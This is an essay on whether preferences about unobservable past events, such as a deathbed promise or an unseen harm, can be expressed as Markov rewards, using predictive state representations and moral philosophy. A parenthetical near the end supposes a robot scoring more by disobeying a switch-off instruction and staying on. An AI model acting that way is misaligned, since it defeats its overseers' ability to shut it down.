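# Caring about past events that make no difference to what can be observed later

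## Histories, predictive states and the events they leave out

In decision theory and in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies agents acting for reward, an agent's preferences can concern how things stand at a given moment or the whole course of events that led there. This distinction depends on what a state is. One standard answer comes from the theory of prediction: a state is a summary of the past that lets an observer forecast the future as well as the past itself would. The smallest such summary leaves out facts that change no forecast, which may include a promise that only one living person heard or a wrong that nobody saw. People still care about such facts. Whether a preference about them could ever be a preference about states depends on how the smallest summary works, and so does whether the answer reflects something in the world or only a choice of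 definition.

### Histories and the Markov property

In the simplest case, an observer watches a source it cannot influence. The source emits one symbol at each time step, and the observer records the symbols and tries to predict the next ones. The record so far is the history. *Agentic Information Theory* (Crutchfield and Jurgens, 2025) models a passive observer of this kind, an agent that builds a predictor of its environment without acting on it.

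A process is Markov with respect to some description of its present if that description screens off the past, meaning that once an observer has it, the earlier history doesn't change the probabilities of what comes next. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2014) gives binary examples that show how greatly the necessary description can vary. For a biased coin it can be empty, because past tosses don't affect the next one. The "Golden Mean" process can produce any binary sequence that never has two 0s in a row. After a 1, the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and after a 0 it must be 1, so the observer needs only the last symbol.

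Their "Even" process emits 1s only in blocks of even length. After an even number of 1s, the next symbol may be 0 or 1, but after an odd number it has to be 1. A block can run to any length, so no fixed number of recent symbols is always enough for prediction. The process is therefore not Markov with respect to its last symbol or its last hundred, though it is Markov with respect to a single bit that records whether the current run of 1s is odd or even. Calling a process non-Markov is incomplete unless one specifies which description of the present is meant.

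### Grouping histories by what they predict

There is a general recipe for finding the right description, which Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, put on a firm mathematical footing. Put two histories $h$ and $h'$ in the same group exactly when they give every possible future the same probability:

$$h \sim h' \iff P(x_1 \cdots x_L \mid h) = P(x_1 \cdots x_L \mid h') \quad \text{for every length } L \text{ and every sequence } x_1 \cdots x_L .$$

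Each group is a causal state of the process. One can picture the groups being formed in steps. The first step puts together histories that give the same probabilities for the next symbol. The second splits those groups wherever the probabilities for the next two symbols differ, the third does the same for the next three, and so on without end.

The biased coin has one causal state, which contains every history. The Golden Mean process has two: the histories that end in 1 and the histories that end in 0. Histories ending in 01 and 11 lie in the same state, so after a 1 the state no longer records the symbol before it, which makes no difference to what follows.

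Shalizi and Crutchfield use "causal" in "causal states" in the weakest sense they can find, a probabilistic form of Hume's regular succession of one kind of event upon another. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) add in *Causal blankets* that causal states are sure to support conclusions about what would have happened otherwise only when the observer sees the whole system. When part of it is hidden, they are only states of best prediction.

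Two histories that have once fallen into the same state stay together as long as the same things happen after both. Suppose $h \sim h'$ and the symbol $x$ follows each of them. For any later sequence $w$,

$$P(w \mid hx) = \frac{P(xw \mid h)}{P(x \mid h)},$$

and since $h$ and $h'$ agree about both the numerator and the denominator, they agree about the quotient. So $hx \sim h'x$. An observer can also throw the history away and update the state from the last state and the new symbol alone. Whatever drops out of the state in this way never comes back into it.

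### Why this grouping and no other

The causal states predict the future as well as the whole history does. They are the coarsest grouping of histories that does so, and no other grouping has both properties.

Causal states predict as well as full histories do, because all the histories in a state give the same probabilities to every future. An observer who knows the state and then learns which of its histories occurred has no reason to revise any forecast. No summary can predict better than the full history, since the history already contains everything in the summary. Shalizi and Crutchfield summarize the result by saying that a causal state keeps whatever in the past still matters for the future.

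For coarseness, take any rival grouping that also predicts perfectly, and suppose that one of its groups mixes histories from two causal states. A forecast from that group is then a blend of two different distributions $P$ and $Q$, with weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. Shannon's entropy $H$, which measures average uncertainty in bits, is strictly concave:

$$H[\lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q] > \lambda H[P] + (1-\lambda)H[Q] \quad \text{when } P \neq Q \text{ and } 0<\lambda<1 .$$

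If a rival way of grouping histories mixes different causal states in one group, it leaves the observer more uncertain about the future than the causal states would, so it does not predict perfectly. Each group in a rival that predicts perfectly must therefore fit inside a single causal state, though a causal state may be split into several groups.

The same argument shows that the causal states are unique. Shalizi and Crutchfield measure the size of a summary by the entropy of its states, the average memory it takes up. If the rival states $R$ only subdivide the causal states $S$, then $H[R] = H[S] + H[R \mid S]$. A rival of the same size must have $H[R \mid S] = 0$, which means that it subdivides nothing and only renames the groups. It can still group histories differently if their total probability is zero, because nobody will ever observe one.

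All of this assumes that the goal is to predict futures of every length. Someone who wanted to predict only the next symbol could often merge histories further. The goal also doesn't include reconstructing the past. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2025), in *Taxonomy of Prediction*, point out that predicting a process forwards and inferring its past from its future generally require different models, even for quite simple processes. Barnett and Crutchfield state the field's fundamental assumption as "only prediction matters", and the theorems identify the best summary given that assumption but do not justify it.

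The proofs also assume that the observer knows the exact probabilities and that the process is stationary, meaning that those probabilities do not change over time. Stationarity is an awkward assumption for a deathbed promise, which happens only once. The next version, which includes actions, does not require stationarity.

### Adding actions

An agent that acts needs predictions of another kind. What it will see depends on what it does, so it wants to know what would follow each course of action open to it. Its history is now the full sequence of its own actions and observations up to the present. Singh, James and Rudary (2012), in *Predictive State Representations*, build their theory on tests. A test $t = a^1o^1\cdots a^ko^k$ is a possible experiment: do $a^1$ to $a^k$ in order and see whether $o^1$ to $o^k$ come back. Its prediction after a history $h$,

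$$p(t \mid h) = P(o^1 \cdots o^k \mid h, a^1 \cdots a^k),$$

is the probability that they do. In form, as *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (2021) notes, histories and tests are the same thing, strings of actions and observations. Histories lie in the past and tests in a hypothetical future.

The predictions $p(t \mid h)$ can be arranged in an infinite table with one row for each history, starting from the empty one, and one column for each test. Singh and colleagues call this table the system-dynamics matrix and treat it as the system itself, since it contains everything that anyone could find out by experiment. *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009) states the same idea as the principle that anyone who knows the expected outcome of every possible test knows everything about the system's state. A predictive state representation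 is a model that uses such predictions as its state. In the common linear form, it keeps the predictions for a finite set of core tests and computes every other prediction as a weighted sum of them. Two histories with identical rows necessarily get the same state.

The table does not require stationarity, and it shows the three results directly for any history that can occur. If we group histories with identical rows, the groups predict as well as the histories do, because a row lists every prediction. Merging two groups with different rows would give at least one history a wrong number for at least one test. Since the rows are fixed, there is only one such grouping.

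Barnett and Crutchfield reach the same place from the other side, by carrying causal states over to channels, which are rules that turn a sequence of inputs into probabilities for a sequence of outputs. They call the resulting minimal model an epsilon-transducer and extend the three results to it. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, apply it to agents. With actions as inputs and observations as outputs, the channel is the environment channel, and their test for whether two histories belong together is

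$$h \sim h' \iff P(\text{future observations} \mid \text{future actions}, h) = P(\text{future observations} \mid \text{future actions}, h')$$

for every course of future action. They remark that this is what a predictive state representation amounts to when it covers all tests and not just a chosen few.

Such a group of histories is the minimal predictive state, or causal state, and any two histories in it are equivalent. The definition treats actions as free inputs, so histories are compared under everything the agent could do, including what it never would do, regardless of how likely it is to do it. In a model of the joint process, by contrast, a particular agent produces the actions, so their likelihood matters.

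### Ann and Ben

A dying friend asks the agent to give some money to one of two people. Before hearing the name, the agent assigns probability 0.7 to Ann and 0.3 to Ben. The friend says a name, the agent promises, and the friend dies. Nobody else heard the name, and no later observation depends on which one the friend said.

That last condition requires more than the spoken word having no effects. If the friend picked Ann because she was in debt, hearing "Ann" would be evidence of her debts. The agent could then check them, and the name would help predict what it found. So suppose that the friend drew lots.

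In the history $h_{\text{Ann}}$, the friend says "Ann", the agent promises, and the friend dies. The history $h_{\text{Ben}}$ is the same except that the friend says "Ben". The table gives made-up probabilities for a few tests. The first test applies just before the friend dies, and the others apply afterwards.

| Test | After "Ann" | After "Ben" |
|---|---|---|
| Friend alive: ask for the name again, hear "Ann" | 1 | 0 |
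| Friend dead: ask for the name again, hear nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Friend dead: give the money to Ann, get a letter of thanks | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Friend dead: give the money to Ben, get a letter of thanks | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Friend dead: keep the money, hear no complaint | 1 | 1 |

While the friend is alive the two histories are in different states, because one available action would tell them apart. It makes no difference whether the agent takes it. The death removes that action's use. After it, every one-step test has the same prediction in both columns, since by assumption no observation depends on the name. Longer tests follow by the chain rule:

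$$p(a^1o^1\cdots a^ko^k \mid h) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(o^i \mid h, a^1o^1\cdots a^{i-1}o^{i-1}, a^i).$$

Replacing "Ann" with "Ben" in $h$ changes no factor in the product, so the product stays the same. The two histories therefore have identical rows and belong to the same minimal predictive state.

The two histories also continue to share a state as long as the agent goes on the same way after both. But the length of the tests matters. If the friend had left a sealed letter with a lawyer, to be opened in twenty years, the two histories would be in different states today, even if no test shorter than twenty years could tell them apart.

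A finer summary that kept the name would take 0.88 more bits on average, the entropy of a 0.7 to 0.3 split, and would improve no forecast, so the extra bits are waste by the standard of the minimality theorem. But the name is still in the agent's history and may well be in its memory, which in this set-up is part of the agent and not something it observes in the environment. Rosas and colleagues treat it as uncontroversial that cognition includes old memories that no present sensation causes and that cause no present action.

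### Recorded and unobserved inert events

An inert event is a past event that makes no difference to the probability of any future observation, given the minimal predictive state and the future actions. Taken literally, this definition is too broad. The state predicts as well as the whole history, so every event in the history qualifies, including those the state retains. For example, the last symbol of the Golden Mean process adds nothing once the state is given, but only because the state already determines that symbol. The interesting inert events are those the state does not determine, and from here on the term refers only to them.

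Whether an event is inert depends on what the agent can observe. If a phone in the room had recorded the conversation and the agent could play it back, the same spoken name would put the two histories in different states.

The agent in the story heard the name, so its history records the event. The event is lost only when the history is reduced to the predictive state. A rule defined on histories can return the right answer in both cases, "Ann" after $h_{\text{Ann}}$ and "Ben" after $h_{\text{Ben}}$, but no rule defined on predictive states can.

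In a variant of this example, the agent arrives a minute late, after the friend has said the name to an empty room. The agent learns that this happened and that the name was chosen by lot between Ann and Ben, but nothing later will depend on which it was. The agent's history is therefore the same whichever name was said. The difference is only in the world history, which is everything that happened, including what no one observed. Since the name was never in the agent's history, summarizing that history cannot lose it. A wrong that nobody saw is an unobserved event of this kind if nothing anyone can later observe depends on it.

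Being unobserved does not make an event inert. Many models in artificial intelligence posit hidden conditions that the agent never sees directly, and the agent keeps what Singh and colleagues call a belief state, a list of probabilities for those conditions given its history. Ordinarily the hidden conditions affect later observations, and the probabilities move as the observations come in. With an unobserved inert event $e$ they cannot move. If the agent does $a$ and sees $o$ after the history $h$, Bayes' rule gives

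$$P(e \mid h, a, o) = P(e \mid h)\,\frac{P(o \mid h, a, e)}{P(o \mid h, a)} = P(e \mid h),$$

because inertness makes the top and bottom of the fraction equal. The late agent starts at 0.7 for Ann and will be at 0.7 for the rest of its life, whatever it investigates.

An agent that wants to do as the friend asked can be certain of paying the right person if it heard the name and remembers it. If it came late, its best option is to pay Ann, who is the right person with probability 0.7. An agent that heard the name but afterwards kept only its minimal predictive state and the odds it started with can do no better than the one that came late.

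## When caring about such an event is non-Markov

An agent that wants to keep its promise does better if it remembers which name the friend said, but the minimal predictive state leaves the name out. Still, some preferences about inert events can be expressed in terms of the current state, including some about events that nobody ever observes, so caring about an inert event is not necessarily non-Markov. Which preferences count as Markov depends on what has to be a function of the state, and researchers have used the word "Markov" for at least three different requirements.

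### Three requirements on a preference

Write $s(h)$ for the minimal predictive state after the history $h$. A plan $\pi$ is a rule that chooses each coming action from what the agent has observed since the present moment, so an agent can follow the same plan after different histories. If $f$ is a string of future actions and observations, the definition of the predictive state gives

$$P(f \mid h, \pi) = P(f \mid s(h), \pi).$$

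An agent has a **present-state utility** if it cares only about the predictive state at the time of evaluation, $U = u(s_T)$. Someone who wants there to be money in Ann's account on Friday, and doesn't mind how or why it got there, has a present-state utility.

An **additive Markov reward** is a utility of the form

$$U = \sum_k r(s_k, a_k, o_{k+1}).$$

Each reward depends only on the state, action and next observation at its time step, but it stays in the total afterwards. This total is the standard objective in reinforcement learning, usually with a discount factor that shrinks later rewards.

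An agent has a **history-independent ranking** if, whenever $s(h) = s(h')$, it ranks plans in the same order after $h$ as after $h'$. This definition involves no numbers.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to the syntax of a language. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, and two reward functions mean the same thing when they refer to the same preferences. On that view, present-state utility and additive Markov reward are ways of writing a preference down, while having a history-independent ranking is a property of the preference itself. This is the property that matters for memory, because an agent with such a ranking can forget everything except the predictive state and still choose just as well.

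### How the requirements are related

A present-state utility always produces a history-independent ranking. An observer can update a predictive state from the old state and the latest events alone, so the state at the time of evaluation is a function $\tau(s(h), f)$ of the present state and whatever happens in between. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) uses an update function of the same kind for "information states", its name for summaries of everything an agent has seen. The expected utility of a plan is then

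$$E[U \mid h, \pi] = \sum_f P(f \mid s(h), \pi)\, u(\tau(s(h), f)).$$

The history enters this formula only through $s(h)$. Equivalent histories therefore give every plan the same value, and so the same rank.

With an additive Markov reward the values can differ, but the ranking still can't. Split the sum at the present moment:

$$E[U \mid h, \pi] = G(h) + V(s(h), \pi),$$

where $G(h)$ is the reward the agent has already earned and $V$ is the reward it can still expect. Equivalent histories may have different values of $G$. But $G$ is the same for every plan the agent could now follow, so it cancels when the agent compares them. A discount factor multiplies $V$ by a positive number, which doesn't change the order either. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) proves the general version: under its axioms, putting a past in front of a set of possible futures multiplies their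 utility by a positive number and adds a constant, and this preserves their order. The multiplier does have to be positive. If some past event had a multiplier of 0, everything after it would count for nothing and the agent would be indifferent between all its later plans.

So if an agent's ranking reverses between two equivalent histories, neither a present-state utility nor an additive Markov reward can represent its preference.

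The reverse implication almost holds for rewards. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, starts from a history-independent ranking and adds the usual axioms of expected utility and dynamic consistency, the requirement that today's preferences about tomorrow's choices agree with tomorrow's own. The values of plans just before an action and just after it must then represent the same order. Two expected-utility functions for one order can differ only by a positive multiplier and a constant, so

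$$V(s, a\pi) = R(s,a) + \gamma(s,a)\, V(T(s,a), \pi),$$

where $a\pi$ means taking action $a$ and then following $\pi$, and $T(s,a)$ is the distribution over next states. This is an additive reward except that the discount $\gamma$ can vary with the state and action, and can even exceed 1.

That freedom makes a difference for agents that dislike risk. Suppose an agent's utility for a total reward $x$ is $1 - e^{-\alpha x}$, a standard form of risk aversion. For a past reward $x$ and a future reward $y$,

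$$1 - e^{-\alpha(x+y)} = (1 - e^{-\alpha x}) + e^{-\alpha x}(1 - e^{-\alpha y}).$$

The past adds a constant and multiplies the rest by $e^{-\alpha x}$, so it never affects the ranking of future plans. But the multiplier varies with the reward earned, which a fixed discount can't reproduce. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that ordinary Markov rewards with a fixed discount cannot express risk aversion about the total reward. A preference can therefore rank future plans independently of history even when no ordinary additive reward with a fixed discount can express it.

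### A promise only the agent remembers

In the example of Ann and Ben, suppose that a kept promise is worth 1 to the agent, a broken one is worth 0, and nothing else matters to it. After $h_{\text{Ann}}$, paying Ann is worth 1 and paying Ben is worth 0. After $h_{\text{Ben}}$, the values are reversed. The two histories are equivalent, so the agent has no history-independent ranking, and its preference therefore has no present-state utility and no additive Markov reward.

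One can also see directly why adding up rewards doesn't work. An additive utility would have to split the value of keeping the promise into a part $f$ for the moment when the friend says the name and a part $g$ for the moment of payment. The two ways of keeping the promise require

$$f(\text{Ann}) + g(\text{Ann}) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad f(\text{Ben}) + g(\text{Ben}) = 1,$$

which add up to 2. The two ways of breaking it require

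$$f(\text{Ann}) + g(\text{Ben}) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad f(\text{Ben}) + g(\text{Ann}) = 0,$$

which add up to 0. But both totals are sums of the same four numbers.

Like the agent that came late, a policy that uses only the state can do no better than pay Ann, which scores 0.7 on average. An agent that remembers the name scores 1.0. The name is this agent's preference memory, which is what it must remember beyond the predictive state to evaluate its options by its own preferences. Remembering the 0.88 bits that were useless for prediction raises its average score by 0.3.

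The example depends on the agent never observing the payoff. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) notes that treating reward as part of the observation separates models that otherwise look alike. The same is true of histories. If a light came on whenever the agent paid the right person, the name would affect what the agent observes later. This is easy to miss because reinforcement learning agents usually receive their rewards as signals. Here the 1 has to be the agent's own valuation of what it did, which nothing in the world can confirm.

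### A lie that is over

Suppose the agent once told a lie that no later observation depends on, but which it counts as a loss of 1 whatever follows. It now has two options, worth 3 and 2. Its totals would be 2 and 1 after the lie, and 3 and 2 after an honest past. The agent cares about the lie, but the same option is better by 1 either way.

An additive Markov reward can represent this preference by subtracting 1 when the agent lies, because the reward may depend on the current action. A present-state utility $u$ can't represent it. If the agent takes the better option after each history, it reaches the same predictive state both times, but the totals are 2 and 3, and $u$ assigns only one value to each state.

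This concern does affect what the agent does, but only beforehand. An agent with this reward lies only if it expects to gain more than 1 by it, whereas for an agent with a present-state utility a lie costs nothing if all its effects disappear before the evaluation. Once the agent has told the lie, the charge is the same under every plan and the agent can forget it without choosing any worse. (A stricter test, which Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, uses to find the smallest state a preference needs, would keep the two histories apart, because it merges histories only if the agent is indifferent between them under every common plan.)

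All this assumes that the lie makes things worse by the same amount whatever the agent does next. If the agent thinks it owes an apology for a lie, and that an apology for nothing is worthless, then whether it lied affects the value of apologizing, just as the promise affects the value of later actions.

### A harm nobody will see

In the next example, the agent never observes the harm. An action has a 0.2 chance of causing a leak that kills the animals in a sealed cave, and nobody will ever enter the cave or learn what happened there. The agent assigns this harm a value of $-10$. The expected value of the harm is $0.2 \times (-10) = -2$, so a reward of $-2$ for the action captures the concern completely. The agent should take the action if its benefits are worth 3, but not if they are worth only 1.

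The preference therefore has an additive Markov reward and a history-independent ranking, even though it concerns a leak that no observation will ever confirm. The agent needs to know only the chance of a leak when it chooses, which in this example depends only on the action. As with the lie, a present-state utility fails if the action itself leaves no trace, because the final state is then the same whether or not the agent took the risk.

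The minimal predictive state does not always determine expected costs, because it only has to meet a requirement about prediction. In control theory, a summary of the past must also meet a separate condition about costs. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) counts a summary as sufficient only if it determines both the expected cost of each action and the probabilities of what the summary will be next.

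Suppose the pipe to the cave has a valve that the agent earlier either closed or left open. Concrete now covers the valve, so nobody can inspect or turn it. The chance of a leak is 0.2 with the valve open and 0.02 with it closed. Since no future observation depends on the valve, the two histories are equivalent, but the expected penalty is 2 if the valve was left open and 0.2 if it was closed. No reward that depends only on the state and the action can equal both.

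Suppose the action's benefits are worth 1 and doing nothing is worth 0. With the valve open, the action is worth $1 - 2 = -1$, so the agent should do nothing. With the valve closed, it is worth $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$, so the agent should act. Now suppose the agent closes the valve half the time. If its policy depends only on the state, it faces an average penalty of 1.1, so it does nothing and scores 0. If it remembers whether it closed the valve, it acts only when the valve is closed and scores 0.4 on average.

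A belief state could solve the problem if the modeller includes the valve among the world's hidden conditions. The agent's probabilities for those conditions will then differ between the two histories, even though all its predictions agree. Belief states can therefore distinguish histories that minimal predictive states treat as the same, but what they preserve depends on which hidden conditions the modeller includes.

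### The general condition

Let $e$ stand for everything relevant that the agent does not observe, in the past or in the future, so that $U(h,f,e)$ is the utility of a whole world history. Then

$$E[U \mid h, \pi] = \sum_f P(f \mid s(h), \pi)\, W(h,f), \qquad W(h,f) = \sum_e P(e \mid h,f)\, U(h,f,e).$$

$W(h,f)$ is what the observable future $f$ is worth after the history $h$, averaged over what the agent can't see. Equivalent histories share the factor $P(f \mid s(h), \pi)$, so any disagreement between their rankings has to come from $W$. And there is no disagreement if the two are related by

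$$W(h',f) = c + m\,W(h,f) \quad \text{with } m > 0 \text{ for every } f.$$

| Concern and options | After one history | After the other | Change in $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise: pay Ann, pay Ben | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | order reversed |
| Lie: better option, worse option | 3, 2 | 2, 1 | $c=-1$, $m=1$ |
| Leak at fixed odds, benefit 1: act, do nothing | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | none |
| Leak with valve, benefit 1: act, do nothing | −1, 0 | 0.8, 0 | only acting changes |

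A mining task in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) has a multiplier other than 1. The agent gets a reward of 1 at a marketplace if it collected gold earlier, 1.1 if it collected platinum, and nothing if it never gets there. If no other observation depends on the metal, having platinum multiplies the value of every future by 1.1. The agent's position doesn't determine the final reward, but plans rank the same with either metal.

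A history-independent ranking can therefore fail only if the inert event changes the relative value of what can still happen, as the promise does, or if equivalent histories give different chances of unseen events that later actions affect, as in the valve example. If whether the leak happened had been settled by yesterday, and the leak called for no response now, a difference in its probability would add the same amount to the value of every plan, so the ranking would stay the same.

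These conditions don't guarantee a failure, because the agent may not have two options whose ranking would change. If the action near the cave brings benefits worth 3, its net value is 1 with the valve open and 2.8 with it closed, so it beats doing nothing either way. The ranking changes only if the agent also has an option worth between 1 and 2.8, such as 2.

The formula assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility. An agent that doesn't may care about the past for other reasons. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1, with a penalty on the variance of its total. Suppose the odds are equal and the penalty is $\lambda$ times the variance. Always choosing 1 scores $1.5 - 0.25\lambda$. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always makes the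 total 1, so it scores 1, which is better when $\lambda$ is above 2. To do this, the agent has to remember the first reward, even if that reward has no influence on anything the agent can still observe.

### Vallentyne on theories of the good

Vallentyne reached much the same condition in moral philosophy, starting from a question about promises and punishment. Teleological theories hold that an action is permissible if and only if its outcome is at least as good as that of any alternative. Philosophers commonly assumed that under such theories, permissibility depends only on the future. In *Teleology, consequentialism, and the past*, Vallentyne (1988) argued that under some of them it also depends on the past.

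Classical utilitarianism looks only forward. Vallentyne uses H.J. McCloskey's example of a sheriff who can prevent deadly riots by executing a pawnshop owner whom the town wrongly blames for a series of crimes. Under utilitarianism, the sheriff should do it if that produces more happiness, and whether the man committed the crimes is irrelevant. Vallentyne argues that the past itself remains irrelevant even though broken promises and unjust punishments damage trust, because the damage depends on what people believe happened. Trust suffers if people believe that someone broke a promise, even if no one made one. Beliefs that people will act on are traces that can affect later observations, so a predictive state can keep them.

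For the past itself to matter, Vallentyne argues, the outcomes that a theory compares must include the past. Suppose that I promised to return your book and then burn it the day before it is due. The future that results contains a burned book and no returned one, but it doesn't contain a broken promise, because it doesn't include my making one. A theory that evaluates only futures can't count the promise against me. Vallentyne's alternative is to evaluate the whole "world scenario", everything that would be true of the world at all times if the agent performed the action. (A footnote allows an exception: a theory that judges futures by how well they satisfy the preferences of past people depends on the past anyway. The dying friend's wish could matter in this way.)

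Including past events isn't enough to make caring about them non-Markov. A hedonist might add up all the happiness in the history of the world. Past happiness is part of every total, but it is the same for every action now open to the hedonist, so it cancels when those actions are compared, as $G(h)$ did.

The theory needs to be "historical", meaning that the ranking of two outcomes has to depend on the past they share. A theory on which the value of a whole differs from the sum of its parts may not be historical. Vallentyne considers one that measures how equally people share happiness at each moment and then adds up the scores over time. The value at a moment depends on how different people's happiness levels compare, but the past moments add the same amount to every option, so they don't affect the ranking.

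His example ranks outcomes by total happiness and breaks ties in favor of the outcome where people's average happiness over time is more equal. In an earlier period Jones had happiness $X$ and Smith had $Y$. The agent can now give 100 to Jones and 200 to Smith, or the reverse, with the same total either way. If $X$ was 200 and $Y$ was 100, the first distribution gives both people an average of 150, while the reverse leaves Jones at 200 and Smith at 100. If $X$ was 100 and $Y$ was 200, the reverse gives both an average of 150. The right action therefore depends on what happened in the earlier period, which nobody can change.

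In symbols, a theory is historical if there are pasts $p$ and $p'$ and futures $f$ and $g$ such that

$$U(p,f) > U(p,g) \quad\text{but}\quad U(p',f) \le U(p',g).$$

If $p$ and $p'$ are equivalent histories and unseen events play no part, this happens exactly when no combination of a constant and a positive multiplier turns one set of values into the other. A concern about an inert event changes the relative value of what can still happen if and only if the agent's theory of the good is historical with respect to that event. Promise-keeping is historical, but the fixed penalty for a lie is not. Vallentyne adds that some contrived historical theories still make no difference to which actions are permissible, so his two requirements are together sufficient only for practical purposes.

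The leak with the valve falls outside Vallentyne's condition. A cost of 10 per leak is not historical at all. He treats the position of the valve as a fact about the present, and a theory that looks only forward can take it into account because he lets outcomes include the objective probabilities of what may follow. The minimal predictive state omits the valve because it leaves out whatever nobody can later observe, even if it still exists.

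Vallentyne also restricts his claim to theories that judge actions by their actual outcomes. He says that if a theory judges actions by the outcomes an agent expects, permissibility depends on the agent's beliefs about the past, not on the past itself. An agent that pays Ann because it remembers hearing "Ann" would also pay her if the memory were false. So a history-dependent ranking makes an agent's choices depend on its record of events, and on the events themselves only as far as the record is accurate.

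### Markov assumptions in the theory of reward

The best-known formal results about which goals a reward can express rest on Markov assumptions that do not all concern the past in the same way.

Pitis assumes a history-independent ranking, but for a given state of the environment instead of the predictive state. He calls this "Markov preference", meaning that preferences over pairs of a starting state and a plan do not depend on the time or the earlier history. One of his several justifications is that designers often build agents that can't use the past. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* also proves that the value functions of standard Markov decision processes, the usual models in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, satisfy all seven of its axioms. If an agent's preferences violate the assumption, its state can be redefined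 so that two histories share a state only if they end in the same environment state and lead to the same ranking of plans. The histories with the promise to Ann and the promise to Ben would then have different states, while the lie and the honest past would share one.

The assumption also rules out any dependence on elapsed time. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent that chooses between work and play each day in an environment with only one state. Play is worth 0.5 with a daily discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 with a daily discount factor of 0.9. Working forever is worth 3.00, playing once and then working is worth 3.20, and playing twice and then working is worth 3.18. The best plan is therefore to play on the first day and work from then on. But an agent that sees only the state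 and repeats this reasoning each day plays forever, which is worth 1.00. To follow the best plan, the agent only needs to count days, although Pitis writes that it must remember the earlier play. Even if it had worked on the first day, it would prefer work on the second, by 2.70 to 2.68.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, assume an additive Markov reward with a fixed discount. The reward may depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on earlier history. They prove that some tasks have no such reward, whether a task is defined as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of sequences of states and actions. They also tested small random environments, sampling 200 sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no such reward.

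Not all of these failures are about the past. One of their tasks accepts only the policy that takes a certain action in a state the agent never reaches. No reward can favour that policy over another that differs only in that state, because the two lead to identical experiences. "Always move in the same direction" on a grid raises a similar difficulty. If moves are deterministic, a policy that always goes right has the same value as one that goes right in every cell the agent visits but would go up in the others. In another task, the agent must take different actions in two successive states, in either order. As with the promise, the first action determines which second action is right, and the same four-number argument shows that no sum of separate rewards can express the task.

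The result also depends on what it means for a reward to express a preference. Skalse and Abate point out that if a reward only has to make one chosen policy optimal, a suitable reward exists for any deterministic policy that depends only on the state. They therefore require the reward to rank all policies correctly, since a learner in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy.

Bowling and colleagues start from preferences over whole histories of observations and actions and ask when an additive reward exists. In one sense it always does. Given a utility $u$, let the reward for a step $t$ after the history $h$ be the change in utility, $r(t;h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$. For the promise, this pays 1 when the agent gives the money to the person named. But to compute it, the agent may need to remember its complete history. What they want is a reward that depends on the latest observation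 and action alone, and they prove that one exists exactly when the preference satisfies the four standard axioms of expected utility and a fifth, temporal $\gamma$-indifference. In terms of utility, the fifth axiom requires

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)],$$

where $t \cdot A$ is the step $t$ followed by the future $A$, and $\gamma(t)$ is a discount between 0 and 1. An earlier step may shrink the difference between two futures, but it can't reverse it. A promise to Ann has to make the difference between paying Ann and paying Ben equal to 1, and a promise to Ben has to make it $-1$. No two non-negative multiples of a single number can be 1 and $-1$.

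*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) drops one of the standard axioms, continuity, which requires an agent to be willing to trade any good against any other at some odds. A preference that meets the remaining conditions still has an additive form, but with a list of rewards in order of priority instead of a single number. So refusing to risk breaking its word for any amount of money doesn't by itself make an agent non-Markov.

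The axiom that Bowling and colleagues use is stricter than a history-independent ranking, because it requires the same order of futures after any past, not only after equivalent pasts. Suppose a lawyer also heard the friend say the name and will answer questions about it. The two histories are now in different predictive states, and a reward that depends on those states can be 1 for the right payment. But the agent's latest observation and action can be the same after either promise, so the preference still violates the axiom. By this standard, promise-keeping is non-Markov even when there are witnesses, for a reason unrelated to inert events.

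Bowling and colleagues also allow the preference to belong to a designer who observes more than the agent does. If the designer's observation at the time of payment includes the name, the designer can compute the reward from it alone. Without such help, the agent can remember the name itself. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) studies rewards that may depend on the entire history of states and actions, and tracks the relevant part with a small device that updates its memory at every step. It proves that an optimal policy then needs only the environment's state and the content of that memory. For the promise, the memory holds either "Ann" or "Ben".

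## The view that the distinction is objective

The preference for keeping the promise to Ann or Ben is not Markov only because the state leaves out the name, so adding the name would make it Markov. According to the view that the distinction between preferences over states and preferences over histories is objective, nobody is free to add it, because the environment determines what the state contains. The view responds to two constructions that seem to make the distinction empty.

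### Two constructions that make the contrast empty

One way to turn a utility $U$ over complete histories into a utility over present states is to define the agent's state at each moment as everything it has done and observed so far. The final state is then the complete history, so $U$ is a function of the final state. This works for every preference over histories, including the preference for keeping a promise that nobody else heard.

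The other construction leaves the state alone and changes the utility. Let $\pi$ be any rule that picks an action after each history, and define

$$U(h) = -(\text{number of steps in } h \text{ at which the agent departed from } \pi).$$

An agent that follows $\pi$ scores 0, which is the highest possible score. It therefore maximizes expected utility, even if $\pi$ only makes a robot twitch. (Giving the agent a point for each correct step doesn't always work. If $\pi$ tells a robot to switch itself off immediately, the robot could score more by disobeying once, staying on and collecting points afterwards.)

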